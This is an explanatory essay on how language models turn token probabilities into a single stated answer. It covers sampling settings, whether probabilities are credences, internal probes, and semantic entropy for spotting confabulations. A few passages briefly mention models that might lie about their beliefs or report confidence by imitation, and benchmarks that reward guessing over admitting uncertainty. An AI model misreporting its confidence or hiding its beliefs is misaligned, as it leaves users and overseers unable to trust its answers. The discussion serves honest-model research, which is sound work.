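# Random sampling and the gap between a language model's confidence and its stated answer

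## How does a language model get from probabilities to one stated answer?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A separate, much simpler procedure then picks one piece, usually with a random draw, and the user sees only the result. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the birth year of a little-known novelist and reads "She was born in 1971." The answer expresses no doubt, but the network may have given 1971 a probability of one in ten and 1961 a probability more than four times as high.

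This reply would be odd coming from a person. People have credences, which are degrees of belief in a proposition, and someone with a credence of 0.45 in 1961 and 0.10 in 1971 would be unlikely to answer 1971 without hedging. Whether language models have credences is disputed, but either way, the mismatch between their probabilities and their stated answer results from how they produce text.

### From text to probabilities

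The network works on tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks, all from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given the tokens so far, it outputs one score for each entry in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, negative ones included. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities, which must be positive and add up to 1. Writing z(v) for the logit of token v, and summing over every token u in the vocabulary:

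p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Suppose the text so far is "She was born in", and only four tokens have any chance of coming next: 1961 with a logit of 1.50, 1963 with 1.10, 1958 with 0.41 and 1971 with 0. (Real systems may split a year into two tokens, but that doesn't matter here.) The exponentials of these logits are about 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 1. They add up to 10, so dividing each by 10 gives the probabilities 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

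Each probability estimates how often a token would come next in text like the text the network learned from. A network is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 60% of the answers it holds at 60% confidence are right. Training pushes a network towards calibration, but as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, it is calibration about whether a token comes next, not about whether a statement is true. If a hundred websites copied the novelist's birth year from one mistaken obituary, a high probability for the wrong year would be a good forecast of the text.

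### Picking one token

So far the model has produced a list of probabilities, not an answer. Aboulalaâ separates reshaping this list from drawing a token from it, two operations that most accounts treat as one. The draw is like throwing a dart blindfolded at a stick one unit long, divided into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities. The piece the dart hits is the next token. The network sets the lengths of the pieces, but the point where the dart lands is random and carries no information about language or novelists.

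The simplest form of sampling draws from the list without changing the probabilities. In the example, it produces 1961, the most probable year, in 45% of draws and a different year in the remaining 55%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable year, here 1961, instead of drawing at random.

Most systems reshape the list before they draw. One way is temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

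p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, a temperature of 0.5 squares them, and rescaling gives about 0.62, 0.28, 0.07 and 0.03. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots instead, which gives a flatter distribution of about 0.35, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.16. As T approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero".

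Truncation removes unlikely tokens, whereas lowering the temperature only makes them less probable. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling (also called nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p, then rescales in the same way. In the example, setting p to 0.7 keeps 1961 and 1963, whose probabilities total 0.75, and rescales them to 0.60 and 0.40.

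| Year | Logit | Unchanged (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-p at 0.7 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1963 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1958 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1971 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p improves on top-k by adapting the number of tokens it keeps to the probabilities. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the text "2 + 2 =", where "4" might hold 99% of the probability, with "I enjoy eating", where dozens of foods are reasonable. A fixed k of 50 keeps 49 wrong answers to the sum, while a fixed k of 5 excludes most of the foods. Top-p at 0.9 keeps one token after the sum and perhaps more than fifty after "eating".

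Truncation is meant to remove gibberish rather than plausible wrong answers, so it does little to help in the novelist example. The usual settings for p are between 0.9 and 0.95, and at 0.95 all four years remain with their probabilities unchanged.

### The probability of a wording and the probability of an answer

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Long sentences therefore have tiny probabilities even when each token is likely. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) calculates in a footnote that fifty tokens at 0.8 each come to about 0.000014. A reader can learn almost nothing from this number about whether the model would give the same answer again, because the same answer can be worded in many ways.

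A person asking for a birth year cares about the answer probability, which is the total probability that the model, run under stated settings, gives an answer with a certain meaning, whatever the wording. Suppose the reply can open with "She was born in", with probability 0.6, or "Her birth year was", with probability 0.4, and that both openings lead to the same split over the four years, with 0.45 for 1961. The wording "She was born in 1961" then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.45, or 0.27, and "Her birth year was 1961" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.18. The answer probability of 1961 is their sum, 0.45.

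A real model can word an answer in too many ways to add up all their probabilities, so researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers. In Keeling and Street's illustration, a model asked a hundred times who directed *Fight Club* names David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times. Fincher's answer probability is therefore about 0.40, across all phrasings of that answer. This probability depends on the model's settings as well as the model itself. In the birth-year example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the answer probability of 1961 from 0.45 to 0.62, although the network is unchanged.

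Greedy decoding can miss the answer with the highest answer probability. Suppose that "Her birth year was" now leads to 1963 with probability 0.80 and to 1961 with probability 0.10, while the other opening stays as it was. The answer 1963 then has probability 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.50, against 0.31 for 1961. Greedy decoding still produces "She was born in 1961", because it selects the more probable opening before it reaches the year and cannot revise that choice. Selecting the most probable option at each step need not produce the most probable sentence, or the answer with the highest total probability across all the sentences that express it.

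### Why systems sample at all

Random sampling was originally built in to improve prose, even if the most probable year is the best bet when a question asks for a date. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. They continued the story with beam search, a method that keeps several partial texts at once and looks for the most probable whole. The result named a Mexican university and then repeated the name over and over, because each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. Human writers regularly use words that the same model rates as unlikely.

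Sampling from the unmodified list had the opposite problem, producing a story about Bolivian cattle that made no sense. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the list, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up too often. Aboulalaâ estimates that if the tail holds 3% of the probability at every step, a 500-token reply is almost certain to contain at least one token from it, and the model then has to continue from the mistake. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling as a remedy in 2019. Across 5,000 generated passages, it came closest to human text in how predictable the words were.

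GPT-2 is old, and its loops alone would be a weak argument for sampling today, but looping is still a concern. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly on hard mathematical and reasoning tasks. This is Google's advice about its own product, though it contradicts the common practice of lowering the temperature when correctness matters (Roitman suggests 0.7 for factual tasks and zero for code and mathematics).

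Aboulalaâ also defends random sampling by arguing that if a continuation is right in 45% of similar contexts, a system should write it 45% of the time, because always writing it would over-represent it. This is persuasive for the first line of a story. But a novelist has only one birth year, so sampling the answer makes the system less accurate.

Users seldom choose the sampling settings themselves. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to a temperature of 1.0, and the companies do not disclose what their own chat products use. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, does disclose its settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Applying these to the birth-year example, in the usual order of temperature before truncation, eliminates 1971 and gives probabilities of about 0.60 for 1961, 0.30 for 1963 and 0.10 for 1958, so about four replies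 in ten would still give a year other than the most likely one.

Developers can no longer change such settings on several recent models. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and Google plans for later generations to reject any request that includes them. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* still tells developers to delete them. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any value other than the default, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says the same restriction applies to those models. Developers therefore cannot request greedy decoding on them. Anthropic's older models accepted a temperature of 0.0, but Anthropic warned that even this setting would not make the results fully deterministic.

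### The frame comes before the year

A language model generates text from left to right. The network cannot compute the probabilities for one position until the system has settled the token before it, so a reply of a hundred tokens takes a hundred passes through the network. By the time the network computes the probabilities for the year, the reply already contains the words "She was born in". Those words commit the sentence to a plain statement of fact, and the draw can only complete it. The four possible results are "She was born in 1961", "She was born in 1963", "She was born in 1958" and "She was born in 1971", and none of them expresses more doubt than the others.

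Any hedge would have had to come from other words in the reply. The reply could have opened with "I think she was born in" or "Sources differ", since such openings had some probability at the first token. The network's state at that point may already reflect how uncertain the year will be, and training may have made a cautious opening more likely in such cases. But the decoding procedure draws the opening and the year separately and never checks one against the other.

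A hedge can also follow the year, as in "1971, or thereabouts". By then, though, the input includes 1971 but not its probability of 0.10, and the network is computing continuations of a sentence that gives that year. If the reply later gives her age when her first novel came out, that age will probably be calculated from 1971 too.

Two people who ask the same question a minute apart can therefore get the answers 1961 and 1963, stated in the same tone. The network may have computed identical probabilities both times. The difference, as Aboulalaâ argues, comes from the random draw and not from a change in the model's reasoning.

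An assertion is a speech act that puts something forward as true, unlike a guess or a supposition. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, but on any view, "She was born in" already had the grammatical form of an assertion before the model produced a year.

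## Which of its probabilities, if any, is what the model believes?

A stated answer can conflict with a model's belief only if the model has one. Suppose a chatbot says a novelist was born in 1971, and the network gave that year a probability of 0.10. This doesn't establish that the model doubted its answer, because 0.10 is one of several candidates for its degree of belief. Another is the probability the network gives to "yes" when asked whether the novelist was born in 1971. A third is the percentage the chatbot states when asked how confident it is. The calculations inside the network may also carry information about the year that never reaches the output. These candidates can differ, and perhaps none of them is a degree of belief.

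Keeling and Street defend three claims about scientists' statements that a model is, say, 75% confident of something. Their semantic claim is that scientists mean these statements literally. Their metaphysical claim is that models may plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Their epistemic claim is that the usual measurements may not track credences even if models have them, in which case most published statements of this kind could be false.

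Under the semantic claim, "confidence" can't be treated as shorthand for a token probability, because researchers attribute to models confidence in claims about films and geography as well as claims about which token comes next. They also don't seem to mean just any useful number they can extract from a model. Many of them want to build honest models, and they worry that a model could give well-calibrated percentages simply by imitating a careful person. In worrying about this, they assume that the model has a real confidence, which the percentages could misreport.

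The best evidence on the metaphysical claim comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Probes can separate true sentences from false ones better than chance, so the activations contain information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that a system whose desires happened to line up with the truth would pass the same test. Even if a model has belief-like states, they might not come in degrees, as credences must.

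### Asking, counting and reading off probabilities

The simplest measurement is to ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street object that the reply is itself a random draw, so a model that answers "75%" might have answered "95%" on another run. This alone is a modest problem, since people's answers also vary slightly from day to day, and averaging many replies would remove the noise. Averaging would help less with incoherence, and *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models cannot report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability.

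Counting a model's answers over many runs avoids relying on its description of itself. But the counts depend on sampling settings that the user or the company chooses, while a credence would presumably be encoded in the network's weights, which training fixes. For instance, a top-p close to zero would make almost any model look certain. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers vary in meaning, depends on the same settings.

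Keeling and Street suggest a partial remedy, which is to set the temperature to 1, the value normally used in training, and top-p to 1, so that sampling excludes no tokens. The answer counts then reflect the probabilities the network learned. They still think this is insufficient, because removing the distortion does not show that those probabilities represented a credence in the first place. Showing that would require an explanation of why a model's credence in a claim should appear as the frequency of an answer, and they know of none.

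In a marketing research paper, *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) use "model choice" for the option a model names in one run. They use "model belief" for the probabilities the network computes for all the options at the token where the choice becomes clear, rescaled to sum to 1. They prove that the two agree on average if sampling is unbiased, meaning a temperature of 1 and no truncation, so under those conditions the counts estimate model belief.

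The proof is easiest to follow in the birth-year example, where the model gives 1963 a probability of 0.30 after "She was born in" and 0.80 after "Her birth year was". A single run puts the model's belief at 0.30 or 0.80, depending on which opening was sampled. The model uses the first opening 60% of the time and the second 40%, so the average is 0.50, which is also how often it answers 1963. At temperature zero it always uses the first opening, and the average falls to 0.30. Temperature therefore affects even probabilities recorded before it is applied to them, because it changes which opening is sampled.

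Sun and Zhang tested the method by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to shop for diapers. It could choose Huggies at 30 cents each, Pampers at one of 16 prices from 25 to 40 cents, or neither, and they ran each price 1,000 times. Model choice varied more between runs, so it needed about 24 times as many for the same precision. Estimating price sensitivity to within 10%, with 95% confidence, took 5 runs per price with model belief and 93 with model choice.

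This is a good reason to read the probabilities directly when a provider discloses them, but it gives little reason to call them beliefs, because the proof holds equally for questions with no true answer, such as which diapers to buy. The proof also implies that answer frequencies and token probabilities are two ways of measuring the same thing, so their agreement is not independent evidence of a credence.

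Another problem with token probabilities is that tokens are pieces of text, while credences are attitudes to propositions. Keeling and Street try several rules for deriving credences from token probabilities. The simplest equates the model's credence in a claim with the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the claim is true. This leaves out replies such as "sure" and "absolutely", so the next rule adds up the probabilities of all affirmative replies. But some probability goes to irrelevant tokens, such as "Basingstoke", so the affirmative and negative totals add up to less than 1. A third rule therefore divides the affirmative total by the sum of the two totals.

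They reject this rule too, because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. The result can also differ between "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", though the proposition is the same.

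### Credence as the share of assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, adopt essentially the rule that Keeling and Street reject. They put the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of every reply that assents, as(p), and of every reply that dissents, ds(p), and define the model's credence as

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose the question is whether the novelist was born in 1961, and replies meaning yes have a total probability of 0.48, replies meaning no 0.32, and evasions 0.20. The credence is 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.32), or 0.60. The definition does not require this to match the answer probability of 1961, which was 0.45. The credences in the four years also need not add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat that kind of coherence as a standard a rational model ought to meet, not as part of the definition of credence.

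They also have a reply to the objection about "probably". A speaker should say "I am certain" only with a very high credence, and we have to measure whether models follow this rule. If hedged replies helped to determine a model's credence, the measurement would be partly circular. This seems right for anyone comparing a model's confidence with its wording, since something other than the wording must then determine the confidence.

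The dependence on how the question is worded is a more serious problem. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models judged whether answers were valid. With no extra training, the margin between the scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid answers above invalid ones well, at 0.887 to 0.980, but the cut-off between yes and no was in the wrong place. Across 90 prompt configurations of five models, this error varied and the models' verdicts varied with it, while the ranking barely changed. If this holds generally, Hofweber and colleagues' formula is a good guide to which of two claims a model favours, but not to how strongly the model favours it.

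The definition's proposers acknowledge that it covers only "revealed belief", the belief a model displays in its replies to questions, and so fails for a model that has learned to lie. Tests of honesty need a way to establish what the model believes without relying on the answer being tested.

Hofweber and colleagues also doubt that every model with a credence score has beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, unlike something merely imagined. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, only teaches a network to predict text. An internal state that helps with this fulfills its function whether or not it is true. Post-training can change that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's replies, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more probable. If raters reward truthfulness, being true becomes part of the internal states' function,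 and the states may then count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues concede that raters can reward only what they take to be true.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are less troubled by the purpose of pretraining. They note that evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things because it was useful. A network might likewise track truth because doing so helps it predict text. They disagree with Hofweber and colleagues partly about what a belief is, because they look at what a state does rather than what it is for.

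Economists can elicit a person's credences by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not want them. Researchers can, on the other hand, inspect and alter every number inside an open model, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker of truth, and they set four conditions that it should meet, each to a greater or lesser degree:

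- **Accuracy:** on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer, the marker should mostly be right.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logic and probability, and give the same result for "A is left of B" and "B is right of A".
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it should work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it in producing its output, so that reversing the marker makes the answers worse.

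Accuracy alone is too weak a test of whether a probe has found what a model believes, as Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work showed. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that picked out true statements with over 80% accuracy, but the test statements contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently found something that coincided with truth in the original data. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a probe could be just as consistent if it tracked what most Westerners believe instead of what is true.

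A single credence cannot show whether a belief survives alongside the other claims a model finds plausible, a question Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) raise in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. If a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

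Their probe sorts statements into true, false and neither, which they interpret as belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. For a believed statement P, they have the probe assess the sentence "Given x, P" for every other statement x that the model does not disbelieve. The graded stability of P is the fraction of these cases in which its probability stays above the threshold for belief, which they set at the lowest probability among the statements the model believes.

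Dies and colleagues applied this to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability alone explained only 39% to 47% of the variation in stability, depending on the subject. To test whether the remaining variation affected behaviour, they paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability, then had a simulated user dispute each one three times. The model's support for its first answer changed more for the less stable belief in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, included zero in 24 and was entirely below zero in one.

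The probabilities for at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements satisfied the laws of probability exactly, but adjusting each number, typically by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, would have made the rest do so. That is respectable by human standards. Still, changing the probe or the formula changed the stability scores considerably, and Dies and colleagues do not claim to have observed a unique set of credences inside the model.

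### Right answers that the model never gives

If probes can find something like a belief, it may differ from the answer the model is likely to produce. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The models were given about 1,700 questions asking for someone's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or a book's author. Each model answered each question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times at temperature 1, and another language model marked the answers. The reference answer was missing from the results for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it by hand.

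They then measured knowledge by taking every pair of one right and one wrong answer to each question and counting how often a given score ranked the right one higher. A model has full knowledge of a question, by that score, if the right answer ranks higher in every pair. External scores included the probability of producing the answer and the probability of "True" when the model is asked to check that answer. The internal score came from a probe trained on separate questions. The probe ranked answers better than the best external score for every model and type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

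One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were as follows:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
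| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of producing an answer ranks the right answer higher in three pairs, the probability of "True" in five, and the probe in all eight. The probability of "True" is similar to Hofweber and colleagues' credence, and it is 0.98 for both Volvo Buses and BMW Group, which cannot both be right.

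For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. That share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the right answer also had a probability below 0.01. Choosing the candidate with the highest probe score gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 21.2% for greedy decoding and 13.3% for a single random sample. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

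These cases are a problem for the view that a model's credence in an answer is the probability it gives that answer. On that view, Gemma had a credence of about 0.76 that BMW makes the bus and about 0.01 that Volvo does, even though the probe of its activations ranked Volvo above BMW. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and a person in that state does not doubt the word they are looking for. So a model may give an answer a low probability without disbelieving it. About one in eighty sampled replies to the B58 question would be "Volvo", and that reply would match the probe better than the usual answer does.

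But the probe may not have found a belief either. In these cases the information doesn't guide the model's answer, so it does badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use. An answer can also rank first and still be doubted, and the probe's score for Volvo Buses was below one half. The probe may also be picking up on the form of an answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* found that ten surface features of an answer could match or beat probes on new data. The hand-added answers in *Inside-Out* came from a database and not from the model, so their form might have made some of them stand out.

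There is also evidence, independent of those added answers, that models hold more than they produce. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can turn right answers that a model rarely produces into its regular answers, without teaching it new facts. This requires the right answer to turn up occasionally, so it does not cover the most extreme cases in *Inside-Out*. The problem also affects large models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% to 98% of the facts it tested but fail to recall 26% to 34% of them directly.

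An answer's probability is most safely read as a description of the model's behaviour. It is the chance that the model will produce that answer under given settings, and a low value can reflect doubt, ignorance or a failure of recall.

### Is temperature 1 still special after post-training?

Keeling and Street argue for temperature 1 because of its role in training. Their argument fits a model that has only been pretrained, but the chatbots people use have also been post-trained. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes post-training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution, since a penalty keeps the new model close to the old one. The resulting probabilities partly reflect which outputs were rewarded.

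*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation of how next-token training can produce calibration over whole answers, if the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be spread over different meanings. The argument covers pretraining and fine-tuning on example replies. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but does not rule it out.

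*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction tuning and human feedback make calibration worse even when accuracy improves, and attributes this partly to how tests are scored. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. A credence in a proposition should not depend on how the question is phrased. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model, and found that the chat version's answers depended more on phrasing.

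Suppose that post-training of this kind raises the probability of 1961 from 0.45 to 0.62 and sharpens the probabilities of the other years to match, without adding any information about the novelist. At temperature 1, the new network would give the same spread of answers as the old one at temperature 0.5. Under Keeling and Street's remedy, the old network's answers at temperature 0.5 would count as distorted, while the new network's identical answers would count as faithful.

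Changing the temperature would reverse this change, but not post-training in general. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that temperature can only sharpen or flatten the preferences a model already has, and cannot move probability to outputs that the model ranks low. If post-training has changed the order of the answers, no temperature will restore the original order.

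Temperature 1 still has the advantage, which follows from Sun and Zhang's proof, that without truncation it is the setting at which counting answers recovers the network's own probabilities. After post-training, it is harder to settle whether those probabilities are credences. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, a model has no beliefs until it is trained for truthfulness. The usual way to do this is with the same kind of training that tends to worsen calibration.

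## What do disagreement and agreement between repeated answers show?

The sentence "She was born in 1971" doesn't show how probable that answer was, but asking the same question again can reveal something about it. If the chatbot then answers 1961 and 1963, the random draw must have made the difference, because nothing else changed. If it answers 1971 every time, the draw had little effect. Anyone can run this test without access to the network. It is a good guide to how much an answer depended on chance, but much less reliable for judging whether the answer is true.

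### Confabulation

People use "hallucination" for almost any false or unsupported output. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) single out one type, which they call confabulation. A confabulation is a false claim that is also arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines a series of random draws. In their first example, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as the mutation KRAS G12C, and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D.

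The answers can also have almost nothing in common. Llama 2 Chat was asked for the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. In different runs it gave four fluent, specific answers: that STARD10 inhibits the mTOR pathway, regulates the actin cytoskeleton, limits recombination during meiosis, and regulates lipid metabolism.

If the novelist was born in 1961, then the answers 1958, 1963 and 1971 are all confabulations. The answer 1961 is just as arbitrary, since a different draw would have replaced it, but the definition covers only errors and so leaves out answers that are right by luck.

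Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from false answers with other causes, such as a misconception in the training data, a reward for saying something false, or a systematic failure of reasoning. A user who sees only one reply can't tell whether a false answer is a confabulation or has one of these other causes. Asking again can help, because a misconception tends to produce the same false answer each time.

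### From repeated answers to a number

Semantic entropy turns the disagreement between repeated answers into a number. Three of the four researchers had introduced it in 2023, and the 2024 version works as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question about ten times, with random sampling, and record each answer and its probability.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
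4. Compute the entropy of the totals.

Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "1961" and "She was born in 1961" belong together as answers to a question about her birth year. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in most of the experiments, classifies whether one answer entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

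Long answers have tiny probabilities regardless of their meaning, so the recorded probabilities need adjusting. Farquhar and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them. They acknowledge that this has little theoretical justification, although it has worked in practice.

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread. Writing P(c) for the total probability of the answers with meaning c, and summing over all the meanings, semantic entropy is

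SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Semantic entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If a model always gives the same year, its semantic entropy is 0. If it gives four different years equally often, its semantic entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

In the birth-year example, the probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 contribute 0.359, 0.361, 0.285 and 0.230 to the entropy, for a total of about 1.24 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the entropy for the same network falls to about 0.94 nats.

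Grouping answers by meaning makes a large difference to the entropy. If the reply can open with "She was born in" (60%) or "Her birth year was" (40%), and the four years keep the same probabilities after either opening, then treating every wording as a separate answer gives eight sentences with a "naive" entropy of about 1.91. The additional 0.67 comes from the choice of opening. A model that always answered 1961 but varied its opening in this way would have a naive entropy of 0.67 and a semantic entropy of 0.

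Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 with top-p set to 0.9. In the birth-year example, this top-p would exclude 1971 and reduce the semantic entropy to about 1.01. The researchers report that their method is not particularly sensitive to such details. This is plausible if the aim is to rank questions, since a change that lowers every score can leave their order unchanged.

When a provider does not disclose token probabilities, a discrete version of semantic entropy uses answer counts instead. If ten replies give 1961 five times, 1963 three times, and 1958 and 1971 once each, the semantic entropy is about 1.17. Ten replies is a small sample. If the model gives 1971 10% of the time, about a third of such samples would not include it. Even so, the discrete version performed about as well as the version that uses token probabilities.

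The method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group that developed the method.

### The right answer gets the same score

Semantic entropy describes how the model responds to a question under certain settings, so it does not depend on which answer the user received. In the birth-year example, the score is 1.24 whether the user reads 1971 or 1961. A high score is a reason to distrust any single answer to that question, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

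Farquhar and colleagues computed semantic entropy from ten answers sampled at temperature 1, but they checked the accuracy of a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1. At that lower temperature, the model in the birth-year example would answer 1961 about 98% of the time. The study's main results therefore show how well disagreement predicts errors in an answer close to the greedy one, but not whether it can distinguish a user who received 1971 from one who received 1961.

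### How well disagreement predicts errors

The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model answered incorrectly has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen question it answered correctly, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three correctly answered questions have entropies of 0, 0.3 and 0.9, and two incorrectly answered questions have entropies of 0.6 and 1.2, the incorrectly answered question has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

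Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, 0.687 for a probe of the network's activations and 0.698 for P(True). P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when it is shown several of its own answers and asked whether one of them is true.

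These tests counted errors of every type, including those that semantic entropy is not meant to detect. The probe could in principle detect those too, but it did worse than semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations made up a large share of these models' errors.

They also adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers extracted 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They scored the claim by measuring the semantic entropy of the answers to each question, counting the original claim as one of the answers, and averaging over the six questions.

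Including the claim makes the score depend partly on what GPT-4 originally wrote. If the three new answers agree with each other, the semantic entropy for that question is 0 when they also agree with the claim and 0.56 when they don't. The method separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) did, and better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only when the researchers discarded more than 20% of the claims, starting with the most suspect.

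Disagreement still predicts errors well in some newer tests. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) applied the discrete version to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on school mathematics problems. The AUROC was 0.871 on 250 problems and 0.863 on another 150. In a separate comparison, five answers per problem worked as well as ten, but using only three lowered the AUROC to 0.791.

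They also asked whether disagreement indicated anything beyond a problem's difficulty. On the school problems it did, since the number of calculation steps in the reference solution had an AUROC of only 0.649. On their artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy reached 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs, but a simple rule based on the number of digits and operations in the question reached 0.839 and 0.830. Sampling ten answers to those problems added no information beyond what was visible in the question.

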